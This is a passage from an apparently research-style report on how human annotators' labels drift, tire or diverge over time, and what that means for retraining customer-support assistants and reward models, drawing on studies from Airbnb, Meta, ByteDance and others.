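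Abdulmumin and colleagues mention an earlier project on Hausa, Igbo and Yorùbá tweets in which agreement also fell from batch to batch. The researchers on that project did not look into the reasons. Nobody in the Setswana project labelled the same tweet twice, so it is impossible to tell from the logs whether any one annotator's labelling changed.

### Annotators who judged the same items twice

Repeating items directly measures self-agreement. *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020) points out that poor self-agreement also lowers accuracy and agreement between people, since someone who changes answers at random cannot reliably match a correct answer or a colleague.

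In *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (Markiewicz, Bajcar and colleagues, 2026), 25 annotators spent four weeks labelling AI-generated dialogues in which someone puts pressure on a teenager. They marked which of 20 social influence techniques the person used, such as flattery or asking for too much first. Ten annotators were experts in psychology or communication, and the others were parents, teachers and adolescents. Each annotator labelled 30 dialogues in the first week, about 175 others over the next two weeks, and the original 30 again from scratch in the fourth.

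Agreement between annotators rose only from 0.319 to 0.327 on Krippendorff's alpha, a chance-corrected measure like kappa, and the difference was not statistically significant. Agreement rose from 0.383 to 0.405 among experts and fell from 0.290 to 0.286 among the others. Annotators' agreement with their own earlier labels averaged only 0.442 (0.514 for experts and 0.394 for the rest), although the two rounds were just a few weeks apart. On average, 65% of the technique labels from the first round were also present in the last.

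Markiewicz and colleagues argue that many of the changed labels were improvements. Annotators often replaced a vague technique, "liking", with the more specific "labelling". Experts listed more possible consequences of giving in to the pressure, 3.27 per dialogue instead of 2.28. The annotators worked faster, taking 5.9 minutes per dialogue instead of 6.6, and felt more confident. They also rated the work as more demanding, with a workload score of 60.6 compared with 50.8 after the first round. The team interprets the higher score as a sign that annotators were becoming aware of their own mistakes, but they may also have been tired after four weeks of labelling.

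To test whether the later labels were better, the team used first-week and fourth-week labels separately to teach language models the same task. With 30 labelled examples in its prompt, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 0.536 with the fourth-week labels and 0.521 with the first-week ones, where 1 means that it named exactly the same techniques as the annotators. Llama-3.1-8B, which the team trained on the labels, scored 0.275 and 0.268. The gains are small, and the test favoured the later labels. Its correct answers came from the same annotators' work in weeks two and three, after a session that answered their questions about the task, while the first-week labels came before that session. If the annotators had only settled on a convention, right or wrong, their fourth-week labels would still match the test better than their first-week ones.

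In a subjective task, two annotators can also come to agree more with each other than with their own earlier scores. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), two annotators scored some texts a second time for how subjective they were. Their new scores had a correlation of 0.678 with each other, higher than the correlation between either annotator's new and old scores. Some of the change was to be expected, since the repeated texts included some on which the annotators' first scores had differed by more than 50 points. Extreme scores tend to become less extreme on a second try, even if the annotator's standards stay the same. Scores also changed for some texts that the annotators had originally scored alike, mostly by up to 25 points.

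There is less evidence over longer periods. In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (Shvets, 2026), one expert divided three Sumerian myths into episodes and gave each episode one of seven functions, such as "contact" or "disruption". The expert did this three times for each myth, at intervals from five weeks to ten months. The expert was fairly consistent in placing the episode boundaries (kappa 0.47 to 0.73) but not in assigning the functions (kappa 0.17 to 0.29). The expert had designed the categories, so unfamiliarity with them can't be the reason. In the longest myth, when the expert gave a passage a different function in one reading than in the other two, it was usually the function of the passage before or after.

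The result suggests that the kind of question matters as much as the time that has passed, though it comes from one person reading ancient myths, which is very different work from customer support. Support agents may find it easy to judge consistently whether a reply promises a refund outside the refund period, but much harder to judge consistently which of two polite replies sounds better. Markiewicz and colleagues also cite a 2023 study of hate speech labelling in which people agreed less with their own earlier labels as time passed, so a repeat after a week may overstate how consistent labels will be after a few months.

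### Crowd workers over nine months

The largest study of long-term annotators found almost no decline. *A Glimpse Far into the Future* (Hata, Krishna and colleagues, 2016) analysed about nine million annotations of photographs from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Some workers briefly described parts of a picture, others wrote questions and answers about one, and others checked whether those questions and answers were right. The records cover nine months for descriptions and three months for the other two tasks.

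Among workers who completed at least 100 tasks, accuracy changed by about a percentage point on average:

| Task | Workers | Accuracy at the start | Accuracy at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describing pictures | 657 | 97.9% | 96.6% |
| Writing questions and answers | 128 | 88.4% | 87.5% |
| Checking questions and answers | 177 | 88.1% | 89.0% |

Checkers also became about 25% faster, from 4.5 seconds per item to under 3.4. Hata and colleagues measured accuracy by the majority vote of other workers, which would miss a drift that everyone shared. But six months later they sent 15,000 descriptions and answers to new workers, whose majority vote matched the old one 99.3% of the time. Group judgements can therefore be very stable for simple questions about what is in a photograph.

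Some workers, though, began to write phrases that fit almost any picture. These phrases were correct, so accuracy did not reflect the change, but they were much less useful. Hata and colleagues estimate that about 7% of those describing pictures and 2% of those writing questions did this. When a support agent chooses between two drafts, the software records only a click, so there would be no text to reveal the same loss of effort.

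The team then ran an experiment with 1,134 workers to find out why quality was so steady. It randomly assigned each worker a target of either 96% or 70% accuracy on hidden test questions, and either showed them their score or didn't. If workers did only as much as they had to, those with the lower target should have been less accurate. Average accuracy was between 93% and 95% in all four groups, and the target made no significant difference. However, the conditions did affect who stayed. Of the 267 workers who had the high target and could see their score, 200 stopped after falling below 96%.

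These records describe people who chose to continue. Crowd workers can stop whenever they are tired or bored, and Hata and colleagues suggest that many did. The website also admitted only workers whose past employers had approved at least 95% of their work, and the 100-task cutoff removed most of those who tried the job and left. The experiment varied the accuracy target at random but not the amount of work, so it does not test what happens when tired people have to carry on, as a support agent must in the middle of a shift.

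Because workers' accuracy was stable, each worker's average on the first five question-writing tasks predicted their accuracy in the last tenth of their tasks to within 3.4 percentage points on average, about half the error of assuming that everyone was average. Even so, it would be risky in customer service to check new annotators carefully and then stop checking them, because refund rules change and the drafts become harder to tell apart.

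### Telephone nurses at the end of a shift

Research on decision fatigue covers periods much shorter than weeks or months. Maier, Powell and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Decision Fatigue in General Practitioners’ Prescribing Decisions*, define it as a gradual shift towards decisions that take less mental effort. The best-known examples are an Israeli parole board that granted parole more often at the start of the day and after lunch, and doctors who prescribed more antibiotics as their shifts went on. *Decision fatigue among military primary care physicians* cites both as evidence of the effect.

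Such patterns can have other causes. If a clinic books its urgent patients first, doctors will make different decisions in the afternoon however alert they are. Researchers can also look through a large set of records and choose, after the fact, which change in behaviour to count as fatigue. To avoid both problems, Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues (2025), in *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare*, fixed their hypotheses and analysis before they saw the data and chose a workplace where tired and fresh staff took the same kinds of calls.

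The data come from Sweden's national medical advice line, where nurses speak to callers and rate how urgently each one needs care on a five-point scale. The full dataset contains 231,076 calls to 174 nurses. Calls went to nurses in roughly random order, so nurses could not pick the easy ones. In the early afternoon, nurses near the end of a morning shift worked alongside colleagues who had just arrived. On average, the morning nurses had been at work for 6.5 hours and taken about 26 calls, while the new arrivals had been there for 0.6 hours and taken four. Most nurses rotated between the two shifts. This arrangement comes close to assigning workloads at random.

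Andersson and colleagues tested whether tired nurses more often gave the rating they usually gave for that type of complaint, and whether they rated callers as more urgent to be on the safe side. They tested both in the shift overlap, using 9,648 calls, and around breaks, using 4,940. All four tests favoured no effect, with Bayes factors above 22, meaning the data were more than 22 times as probable if fatigue made no difference as they were under the increases the team had specified in advance. A pilot analysis of 203,100 earlier calls had similar results, although ratings in the pilot varied with the time of day in a way that someone could have mistaken for fatigue.

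The nurses' results are the strongest evidence in this section about tiredness at work. Like customer support, the nurses' job involves a queue of conversations, repetitive but skilled decisions and a written record. The Airbnb team warned that annotation might tire its support agents, but the nurses' results make a large effect within a normal shift less likely.

Andersson and colleagues' study of nurses does not rule out a small effect of decision fatigue. They designed it to detect a difference of a fifth of a standard deviation (Cohen's d = 0.20), equivalent to a habit rising from 40% to 50% of decisions, and they say that a weaker effect could exist. In feedback on customer-service assistants, even a three-point shift towards warm replies can matter once training magnifies it. The team also tested for shortcuts in a particular direction, not for random mistakes, and did not check which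 ratings were medically right. If a tired nurse rated some callers too high and others too low, her average would stay the same and she would give her usual ratings less often, which the team counted as evidence against decision fatigue.

More is also at stake in a nurse's urgency rating, which is the main product of the call and could harm someone if done carelessly. For a support agent, choosing between two drafts is an extra task, secondary to settling the case. If the agent is tired, the quality of that choice may suffer well before the quality of the conversation does.

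### Examination markers over several weeks

Exam boards have tracked the consistency of human judges for decades. In England, Wales and Northern Ireland, examiners attend a meeting to standardise how they apply the mark scheme, then mark scripts for two to three weeks. *Marking consistency over time*, a paper from the exam board AQA, describes research in which leniency stayed reasonably consistent, though it varied somewhat between grading periods. Senior examiners and exam board staff, however, told AQA they had the impression that marking becomes less accurate as the meeting recedes and the deadline approaches. If they are right, examiners could be forgetting the standard or hurrying to finish, and the impression alone does not show which.

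*How effective is fast and automated feedback to examiners* (2009) refers to research showing that some examiners "drift a little over time" in leniency or severity. A little drift matters more than a steady bias of the same size because it is harder to correct. If an examiner is consistently three marks too harsh, the exam board can add three marks to each script, but no single correction works for an examiner who becomes harsher halfway through. Feedback during marking can also cause drift, since an examiner who responds to it may mark later scripts differently from earlier ones.

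*Changes in the severity of marking*, a University of Bristol report, used quality checks that the marking agency had already collected to study whether markers' severity changed over the marking period for England's 2008 Key Stage 3 writing tests. As in most studies of decision fatigue, nobody had assigned workloads at random. Fast or confident markers may take on more scripts, and that alone can make people with high workloads look different from the rest. *Which is better one experienced marker or many inexperienced markers* describes an advantage exam boards have over most companies, which is that they slip scripts with known marks into each examiner's pile without identifying them. A company could use anchor items in much the same way.

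The examiners' records measure how severely examiners mark in general. When a support agent compares two drafts, the agent's general severity affects both and cancels out, so the records are a better guide to ratings of single replies than to preference pairs.

### Fatigue, drift, learning and shared standards

A fall in agreement over several months can come from tiredness during the working day, from a lasting change in one person's judgement, from learning that some people do faster than others, or from colleagues who no longer apply the same rules. Each of these would look different if support agents judged the same pairs repeatedly:

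| Change | What repeated judgements would show | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Fatigue within a shift | Choices worsen with hours worked and recover after rest | Andersson and colleagues found no shift towards shortcuts among nurses; earlier positive findings had weaker designs |
| Drift over months | One person's choices move gradually and do not recover after rest | Some examiners drift a little; the photograph workers of Hata and colleagues stayed accurate |
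| Learning | Choices change early on and move closer to a correct answer | Markiewicz and colleagues found modest signs, mainly among experts |
| Loss of shared standards | Each person stays consistent, but people disagree with one another | Possible in the Setswana project; clearest when a new annotator joins |

In the simplest case, agreement between annotators falls because a newcomer joins. In *Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication* (2026), three experienced annotators judged whether online posts were stigmatising, and all three agreed on 62% of them. In the next round, a newcomer worked with two annotators from the earlier rounds, and full agreement fell to 39%. The newcomer saw stigma in 66.7% of posts, while the other two saw it in 30.0% and 24.7%. Agreement fell because the newcomer had a different idea of stigma. A manager who looked only at the overall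 figure might have told everyone to rest, which would not have fixed the disagreement.

Customer-service teams often gain and lose staff, so this kind of disagreement probably affects them as well. It can also arise among existing staff, since teams on different shifts may hear different explanations of a new refund rule or copy different senior colleagues. The Setswana results fit this account, because the annotators practised and discussed their labels at the start and then worked more and more separately. But waning attention and an early habit of conferring could also explain the results, and a study of three students at one university is too small to distinguish between these explanations.

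The evidence for lasting change in individual judgement varies greatly with the task. The photograph workers mostly had plain facts to check, and their judgements hardly changed over months. The expert reading Sumerian myths had no correct answer to return to, and their judgements changed a great deal, though not in any direction that would count as drift. Choosing between support replies involves both kinds of judgement. If one draft breaks the refund rule, an agent who knows the rule can check the draft against it. If both drafts follow the rule and differ only in warmth, the agent has no such reference point, and it would be unsafe to assume that they would make the same choice in June as in January.

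Learning can make good annotators look inconsistent. A new support agent might pick draft B in the first week, read the refund policy, and pick draft A in the fourth. The agent's judgement has improved, but the changed answer lowers their self-agreement. Weekly retraining would benefit from the agent's later labels, but a company that filtered out inconsistent annotators might remove this agent and keep someone who chose B both times.

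In all of these studies, the labels had no effect on what people judged next. The tweets, photographs and scripts already existed, and nurses' ratings did not make later callers harder to assess. When an assistant is regularly retrained, earlier labels affect later drafts, and obvious mistakes may become rare. A support agent who has seen only acceptable drafts for weeks might stop expecting errors and miss the next draft that wrongly promises a refund. None of the long-term records shows how often that happens.

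## Field pilots in customer support

In Airbnb's Agent-in-the-Loop pilot, Zhao and colleagues had support agents label an assistant's drafts during their normal work. This is the closest published test of a support team whose labels shape the drafts it judges next. The pilot produced more consistent labels and a better assistant, but it was too short to show whether the labels would stay as good for months. Other studies have followed support agents for longer, but they measured how often agents used the assistant's suggestions, and people can use a suggestion without judging it carefully.

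### How the Airbnb pilot worked

In Airbnb's earlier process, annotators labelled past conversations and simulated cases separately from live support, using spreadsheets and a separate labelling tool, and each model update took three months. In the pilot, 40 support agents labelled cases while they helped customers in the United States. They used a messaging channel where Airbnb has to reply within hours rather than at once, so customers were not waiting at the screen. Each agent labelled about 11 cases a day, and together they labelled more than 5,000.

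Airbnb's assistant searches company documents before it drafts a reply, so the agents judged its sources as well as its wording. For the customer with the broken zip, an agent would have gone through four steps:

1. Choose the better of two drafts and mark it as slightly better, better or significantly better.
2. Record whether to use the draft, and explain why.
3. Rate the relevance of the documents behind the draft, such as the refund rules.
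4. Flag information that the assistant lacked, such as a courier note showing that the coat arrived late.

The fourth step records knowledge that ordinary preference pairs leave out, but the labelling took time. In a separate experiment, the median times for the four steps added up to just under six minutes per case, or about an hour a day for 11 cases. The mean times added up to almost 16 minutes per case, or nearly three hours a day. Zhao and colleagues consider the medians a better guide because a minority of cases took very long. The 40 agents still got through about as much customer work as colleagues who did no labelling. That is encouraging, but people may be willing to do an extra hour of work a day for a short pilot and not for a year.

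### What "agreement" means here

Zhao and colleagues counted an agent's labels as agreeing if they were consistent with the reply the agent sent. Human experts and a language model looked for conflicts between labels and replies, and the published score averages the experts' and the model's results. Labels would conflict with a reply if, for example, the agent marked draft A as better but sent draft B, rejected a draft because of its formatting but then used the same formatting, or called a cancellation policy irrelevant but then explained it to the customer.

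Agreement was higher in the pilot than in the earlier process for all three labels that Airbnb scored in both. The last two columns come from the separate experiment, which tested when agents should label.

| Label | Earlier process | Main pilot | Experiment: labelled during the conversation | Experiment: labelled afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred draft | 63.5% | 83.2% | 67.5% | 66.9% |
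| Decision to use a draft | 72.1% | 77.5% | 75.5% | 75.2% |
| Relevance of documents | 43.6% | 92.3% | 94.6% | 95.1% |
| Missing knowledge | Not scored | Not given | 76.5% | 63.9% |

The relevance labels improved most, probably because the agents had just used the documents to answer a customer. But the two processes also differed in their tools and cases, so live labelling may not account for all of the improvement. An agent who labels and replies in one sitting also has less opportunity to be inconsistent than an annotator who works from old conversations that someone else may have handled.

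If the preferred draft would match the sent draft half the time by chance, kappa for preferences is 0.66 in the pilot and 0.27 in the earlier process.

Consistent labels can still be wrong. Fatigue could raise the score, because a tired agent who clicks on the first draft and sends it unread creates no conflict, while a careful agent who prefers draft A, then finds the courier note and offers a refund after all, does. Zhao and colleagues do not report how often two agents, or the same agent on two days, labelled a case alike, so their scores cannot reveal rater drift.

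### Gains from retraining

Airbnb used the labels to retrain the models that find documents, rank them and write replies. In tests, the retrained assistant's top 75 search results contained 70.8% of the relevant documents, up from 63.4%. Its correctness score rose from 0.851 to 0.882, and its helpfulness score rose from 0.658 to 0.713. Human annotators preferred the retrained assistant's replies in 60% of comparisons and the old assistant's in 33%.

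Labels from the earlier process produced 49% to 60% of the gains in document search, correctness and helpfulness, even though their agreement scores were much lower. This fits the theory that training tolerates a fair number of random mistakes. But Zhao and colleagues do not give the size of the earlier dataset, so a difference in size may have affected the comparison.

The test also favoured the pilot's labels. Zhao and colleagues trained on the first 90% of the data and tested on the last 10%, so the test cases came from the same project as the training cases and from nearly the same time. At the pilot's pace, the last tenth of 5,000 cases is little more than one day's work. The helpfulness score came partly from GPT-4 and partly from a model trained on human experts' preferences. If the agents and the experts both preferred warm replies, training on the agents' preferences would raise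 the score even if customers did not benefit.

Zhao and colleagues treat better model performance as a sign of good labels, but this reasoning fails if the labels and the test share a bias. The rise in correctness is stronger evidence, because reviewers checked the replies against the facts and company policy.

### Labelling during the conversation or afterwards

In live chat, a support agent cannot spend several minutes labelling a case before replying. Zhao and colleagues therefore ran an experiment on about 2,000 cases, in which agents used the same tool either during the conversation or after it had ended. Waiting made almost no difference to the first three labels, but agreement on missing knowledge fell from 76.5% to 63.9%. This makes sense because an agent can reread two drafts later but may not remember every record they opened while handling the case. Zhao and colleagues recommend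 flagging missing knowledge immediately, if the channel allows it, and leaving the other steps until the customer has an answer.

The size of the drop depends on who did the checking. The experts' score fell by 6.5 percentage points, which is still statistically significant, and the language model's fell by 18.5. Zhao and colleagues justify averaging the two scores by citing a correlation above 0.90 between them. But the eight pairs of average scores in their appendix also give a correlation above 0.90, so the reported figure seems to show that the experts and the model gave high and low scores to the same labelling steps, not that they found fault with the same cases.

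Agreement on preferences was only about 67% in both halves of the experiment, compared with 83.2% in the main pilot at the same company. Zhao and colleagues do not explain the gap. It is probably too large to be chance, since the sampling error for 1,000 cases is about 1.5 percentage points. The agents may have had harder cases, or drafts that were more alike. If the experiment came after the main pilot, the agents may have become less careful, although the other labels that Airbnb scored both times changed little.

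If every conflict were a labelling mistake, a third of the preferences would be wrong. In Gao, Alon and Metzler's experiments on noisy preferences, models deteriorated quickly at error rates not far above that. The true error rate is probably lower, because agents sometimes have a good reason to send the draft they liked less, and Airbnb filters out some inconsistent examples before training.

### Fewer than twelve working days

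Forty agents who each label 11 cases a day would reach 5,000 in fewer than 12 working days, or in 16 if the experiment's 2,000 cases were additional. Zhao and colleagues do not give dates, and the pilot may have lasted longer if some agents were away or started late. But however long it lasted, 5,000 cases is only 125 per agent. An agent who labelled 11 cases a day for a year of 230 working days would label about 2,500. The students who labelled Setswana tweets still agreed well after their first 1,000 tweets, and their agreement fell only later.

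An average for the whole pilot would also hide any trend within it. Agents who stayed at 83% agreement throughout would have the same average as agents who fell steadily from 93% to 73%. Zhao and colleagues did not publish scores for each day or each agent, which would distinguish the two cases.

They warn that prolonged labelling could add to agents' workload and cause annotation fatigue. They also note that the short study limits what they can say about how labelling practices change over time or work in larger teams. Their suggested remedies are rotating the task among agents, adjusting workloads, giving people breaks from labelling, and providing training and incentives. The pilot did not test any of these.

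Zhao and colleagues also propose much shorter labelling tasks that agents skip by default. This would reduce the load, but labels would come mostly from agents who felt like giving them and cases that provoked an opinion. The team suggests correcting for this by giving more weight to the kinds of cases that agents often skip. This works only if the company knows why agents skip labels. For example, if agents skip them when tired and the software does not record tiredness, the weights will not account for it.

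Zhao and colleagues say that live feedback deals directly with changes in human preferences. It would bring a new refund rule into training within days, but it would pass on a tired team's habits just as quickly. In the published conference version, Zhao and colleagues suggest storing company policies in small units with version numbers and validity periods. If each label recorded the version of the rule that the agent had followed, engineers could tell which old labels a rule change had made wrong.

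### Sending a draft as a label

When a support agent sends a draft, the software can store that decision as a label with no extra work. However, the label does not show whether the agent sent the draft because it was right, because the queue was long, or out of habit.

Suppose that 60% of an assistant's drafts are good enough to send. An agent who reads every draft sends those and rewrites the others. Later, the agent stops reading a quarter of the drafts and sends them unedited. Adoption rises to 70% (0.75 × 0.60 + 0.25), and one in seven of the drafts that customers receive is bad. Adoption would also reach 70% if the assistant improved while the agent kept reading every draft. A manager who saw only the adoption rate would probably be pleased in both cases. Retraining would do harm in the first case because the unread drafts would enter the training data as examples of good replies.

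Rejections are ambiguous too. At T-Tech, more than a third reflected personal preference or optional steps. Even decisions that agents record explicitly, as they did at Airbnb, can be hard to interpret. The score for the adoption label rose from 72.1% to 77.5%, the smallest improvement among the three labels that Airbnb scored in both processes.

Airbnb also used adoption to measure success, and Zhao and colleagues report that it rose by 4.5% after retraining. Growing familiarity with the assistant could also have raised adoption. Comparing the old and new models over the same days would rule this out, but Zhao and colleagues do not say whether they did so.

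### How reliance on suggestions changes over months

The best long-term evidence on adoption comes from *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023), a study of 5,172 support agents at a large American business-software company. Most of the agents were in the Philippines. The company introduced an assistant, built on a GPT model, that suggested replies during chats, mainly between autumn 2020 and early 2021. The study includes data on 1,636 agents who used the assistant, and they followed 38% of its suggestions on average.

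The share of suggestions that agents followed rose over the first five months. Agents with more than a year's experience began at about 30% and those with less than three months' experience at 37%, but the two groups had converged by the fifth month. Agents who initially followed the fewest suggestions began to follow more, while those who initially followed the most stayed at just over half. The share also rose for individual agents, so the increase did not come only from sceptics leaving the company.

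The agents may have learned that the suggestions were useful. Those who followed the most suggestions in their first month became almost 25% more productive, compared with 10% for those who followed the fewest. This does not prove that following suggestions caused the difference, since agents who were more willing to follow them may differ in other ways. Agents also seem to have learned from the assistant. When it broke down after several months of use, they still finished chats faster than they had before getting access to it, particularly if they had followed its suggestions closely from the start.

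The most skilled agents increased their use of suggestions as quickly as everyone else, although the assistant did not make them more productive overall and slightly reduced both their resolution rate and their customers' satisfaction. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that these agents may have relied on the assistant too much, because accepting an adequate suggestion takes less effort than writing a better reply. Bonuses may have encouraged this. They were usually based on chats per hour and the share of chats resolved, and managers estimated that they made up 20–40% of a typical agent's take-home pay.

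Agents could also have accepted more suggestions because the suggestions improved. However, agents who received the assistant later, and so started with a more recent version, gained about as much in their first month as earlier users had. Brynjolfsson and colleagues take this as a sign that the model was not getting worse, but it also gives little reason to think the model was getting much better. An agent's decision to follow a suggestion may therefore be weaker evidence of the suggestion's quality in the agent's fifth month than in the first.

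The company's measure of adoption adds to the doubt. The company counted a suggestion as followed if the agent copied it or typed something very similar, so an agent who had picked up phrases the assistant often used could match a suggestion without reading it. The similarity between the most and least skilled agents' messages did rise after they began using the assistant, from 0.55 to 0.61 on a scale from 0 to 1, although changes in chat topics could explain some of the increase.

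These changes matter for retraining because the company used the best agents' conversations to keep training the model. Brynjolfsson and colleagues warn that the training data will contain fewer original solutions if those agents increasingly accept suggestions. If 100 agents use the same wording, their replies also provide less information than 100 independent replies would. The assistant offered no suggestion in 30–40% of chats, so those chats produced no adoption label. This was partly because it made no suggestions when it had too little training data, so feedback was missing where data was already scarce.

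*Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which Alibaba randomly gave some after-sales agents an assistant that diagnosed the customer's problem and proposed a solution at the start of each chat. Agents with the assistant worked faster and received better customer ratings on average, but their customers were no less likely to return with the same problem within three days. Among the fifth of agents with the best earlier ratings, the assistant led to lower ratings and more customers returning with the same problem.

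Ni and colleagues suspect that the assistant caused this decline by disrupting the way Alibaba's top agents handled several chats at once, because those who used it spent longer away from each conversation and replied more slowly in its later stages. Over-reliance is probably not the explanation, since the top agents used the assistant less than their colleagues did, followed it less closely and were more sceptical of it.

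At the software company, agents of all skill levels followed suggestions about equally often, but at Alibaba the best agents followed them less often than their colleagues did. A model trained on the suggestions adopted at Alibaba would therefore learn less from the best agents and more from everyone else. Staff turnover could change this balance from month to month, even if no agent's opinion of the drafts changed. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite industry estimates of 60% annual turnover in contact centres, a rate at which a team of 40 would lose about two people a month.

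Brynjolfsson and colleagues tracked how often agents followed suggestions, and Ni and colleagues measured the effects on service, but neither study checked whether agents were right to follow or ignore particular suggestions over time. It is still plausible that agents become less careful. Ni and colleagues cite Dell'Acqua (2022), who found that people often put in less effort as AI tools improved. If that applies to support agents, their feedback could gradually get worse as it improves the assistant.

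### Feedback in other support systems

Some companies rely less on their support agents' day-to-day choices. *Benchmarking and Learning Real-World Customer Service Dialogue* (Gao, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes OlaMind, a method ByteDance uses to train its support assistant. It begins with conversations by top-performing staff, identified by high resolution rates and five-star ratings. A language model extracts the reasoning and strategy behind their replies, and the assistant learns from the results after reviewers check them. During reinforcement learning, other language models then score new replies for quality, compliance with company policy and correct use of software tools. A second round also penalizes risky promises and hallucinations (false or unsupported statements).

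Training on the experts' replies alone made the model worse on ByteDance's test of risky statements, such as admitting liability or promising too much. The failure rate rose from 31.1% for the original model to 39.5%, compared with 8.7% for the full method. Gao and colleagues attribute this to copying the surface of a reply without the reasoning behind it. A human expert may also have the authority to make an exception that the assistant should never offer. A support agent's highly rated replies are therefore not necessarily safe training examples.

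People still check some of the automatic judges' decisions. When ByteDance trained its hallucination detector, human reviewers examined the replies it flagged, while other language models checked the replies it passed. An error that all the models missed would therefore enter the training data as a correct reply without anyone having read it. The finished detector matched human annotations in 82.6% of cases.

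In live trials, the finished assistant increased the share of conversations that users marked as resolved by 28.9% in community support and 18.4% in livestream support. ByteDance then had annotators check conversations every day, and the annotators found serious business risks in fewer than 0.05% and hallucinations in fewer than 10%. Gao and colleagues do not report whether the annotators' own accuracy changed. If the annotators became less attentive, they would find fewer errors and the assistant would seem to improve. The 95% agreement between annotators was measured in a single evaluation of 1,000 examples, so it cannot show whether their standards shifted.

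*MindFlow+* (Gong, Huang and colleagues, 2025) comes from Xiaoduo, a Chinese company that develops AI for online shops. The team gives the model several replies to the same question, each with a score, such as 1 for a preferred reply or 0 for a poor one. Because the score appears in the text just before the reply, ordinary supervised training is enough for the model to learn what kind of reply goes with each score. The scores come from human preferences or from automatic measures of relevance, accuracy and coherence, but the team does not say how many came from people.

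Xiaoduo's results show a risk in using past replies as examples. One version of the model learned to look up products and imitated the replies in the original data, many of which were phrases such as "please wait". Only 14% of its replies were acceptable, compared with 58% for a version trained without the lookup steps. Support agents usually write "please wait" before finding something out, but a model may copy the phrase and leave the customer waiting for nothing. Adding scored replies to the lookup training raised the share of acceptable replies to 94%.

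Gong and colleagues call their system "self-evolving", but they tested it offline on a fixed set of 150 questions from one shop. A language model judged the answers after they had adjusted its instructions to match a small set of human scores. They do not report how the quality of the labels changed over time.

Intercom, which sells a support assistant called Fin, learns mainly from how conversations end. According to Intercom's *Was that helpful?*, the company measures Fin's performance mainly by its resolution rate and charges US$0.99 per resolution. VentureBeat's *Intercom's new post-trained Fin Apex 1.0 beats GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6* reports that Intercom trained Fin Apex 1.0 with reinforcement learning based on resolution outcomes, and that Fin resolves two million queries a week. Intercom also planned search and ranking models for Fin that would learn from every resolved conversation.

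This kind of feedback does not tire support agents, but it may overcount successes. Intercom classes some resolutions as "assumed". If these include customers who leave without complaining, a false promise of a refund could count as a success. Intercom also charges per resolution, which gives it a reason to count generously, although clients who check their bills would discourage this.

The conversations Intercom learns from also differ from those Fin handles. Intercom says it excludes some clients from training the models behind Fin, including those whose data it hosts in Europe or Australia. If refund rules or customers' expectations differ in those regions, the models will learn less about them from resolved conversations.

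There appear to be no public figures on how the accuracy of Fin's resolution labels has changed over time. Even two million labels a week would not reveal a particular kind of wrong answer if customers tended to leave without objecting to it.

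## Reward models tested on later batches of labels

The customer-service pilots do not show how well a reward model predicts labels given after its training has ended, but Meta has published figures on this for social chat. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of a model that plays user-created characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Annotators ranked its replies by how engaging they were, so there was no policy, such as a refund rule, to determine which reply was correct. The cycle is otherwise close to what a support team might run. Meta released a version, collected conversations with it, had annotators label them, and used the labels to train new reward models and the next version.

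### Four reward models and four batches

Annotators gave two kinds of labels. For static labels, they read a finished conversation and judged the last replies. For interactive labels, they chatted with a character and judged its replies turn by turn. In late 2024, Nie and colleagues trained four reward models, each on all the labels up to a certain date, and tested every model on four dated batches of labels. The table gives the share of preference pairs in which the model scored the chosen reply higher (guessing would score 0.5), first for static and then for interactive labels.

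| Trained on labels up to | 23 September batch | 18 October batch | 18 November batch | 29 December batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 September | 0.725 / 0.608 | 0.572 / 0.503 | 0.558 / 0.500 | 0.575 / 0.513 |
| 18 October | 0.715 / 0.634 | 0.721 / 0.644 | 0.557 / 0.510 | 0.555 / 0.521 |
| 18 November | 0.732 / 0.645 | 0.743 / 0.624 | 0.725 / 0.628 | 0.619 / 0.546 |
| 29 December | 0.742 / 0.644 | 0.735 / 0.631 | 0.754 / 0.648 | 0.742 / 0.669 |

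The September model scored 0.725 on its own static batch, within the 65–75% range that Interconnects' *Llama 2 follow-up*, a newsletter article, gives as usual for reward models. On the October batch, dated 25 days later, it scored 0.572, about a third of its earlier advantage over guessing. On interactive labels it scored 0.503, no real improvement on guessing.

Accuracy then stopped falling. The September model scored 0.558 on static labels dated eight weeks after its training data and 0.575 on those dated 14 weeks after. An immediate drop followed by no further decline suggests that each batch differed from the ones before it. A slow shift in annotators' tastes in one direction should have kept lowering the scores. Nie and colleagues also conclude that the batches captured fairly distinct preferences.

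The December column is a better test of ageing because the test labels stay the same and only the training data differ. The September and October models scored 0.575 and 0.555 on December's static labels, so an extra month of labels did not help. The November model scored 0.619, which could be because its labels were fresher or because it had more of them. The table gives no batch sizes or margins of error, so differences of a few points may mean little.

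The models may also have been tested on pairs they had trained on. Nie and colleagues do not say whether they held back pairs for this table, although Meta kept training and test conversations apart when it compared versions of the chat model. If no pairs were held back, 0.725 partly reflects memorization, and the drop to 0.572 exaggerates how much the batches differed. The flat line after October is safer evidence, since the September model had trained on none of those labels.

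Labels can become outdated more gradually. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) describes models trained on one person's answers and tested on the same person's later ones. In three of the four settings tested, error rates for some participants rose with the number of questions since training, although one further result narrowly missed statistical significance. The study follows individuals, but Meta's batches mix many annotators, whose changes may cancel out.

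### What changed between the batches

Meta released a new version of the chat model between consecutive batches, on 30 September, 25 October and 25 November. So annotators compared different replies each time, which alone could have caused much of the drop.

Suppose the shop's assistant often forgets to offer an exchange. In 45% of pairs only one draft mentions it, and support agents always choose that draft. A reward model that has learned only this preference gets those pairs right and guesses on the rest, so its accuracy is 0.45 + 0.55/2, or 0.725. Retraining then teaches the assistant to mention the exchange almost every time. A month later only 15% of pairs differ in this way, and the same reward model's accuracy is 0.15 + 0.85/2, or 0.575. The support agents are as careful as before and the refund rules are the same, but accuracy has fallen because fewer pairs differ in the one feature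 the reward model learned to recognize.

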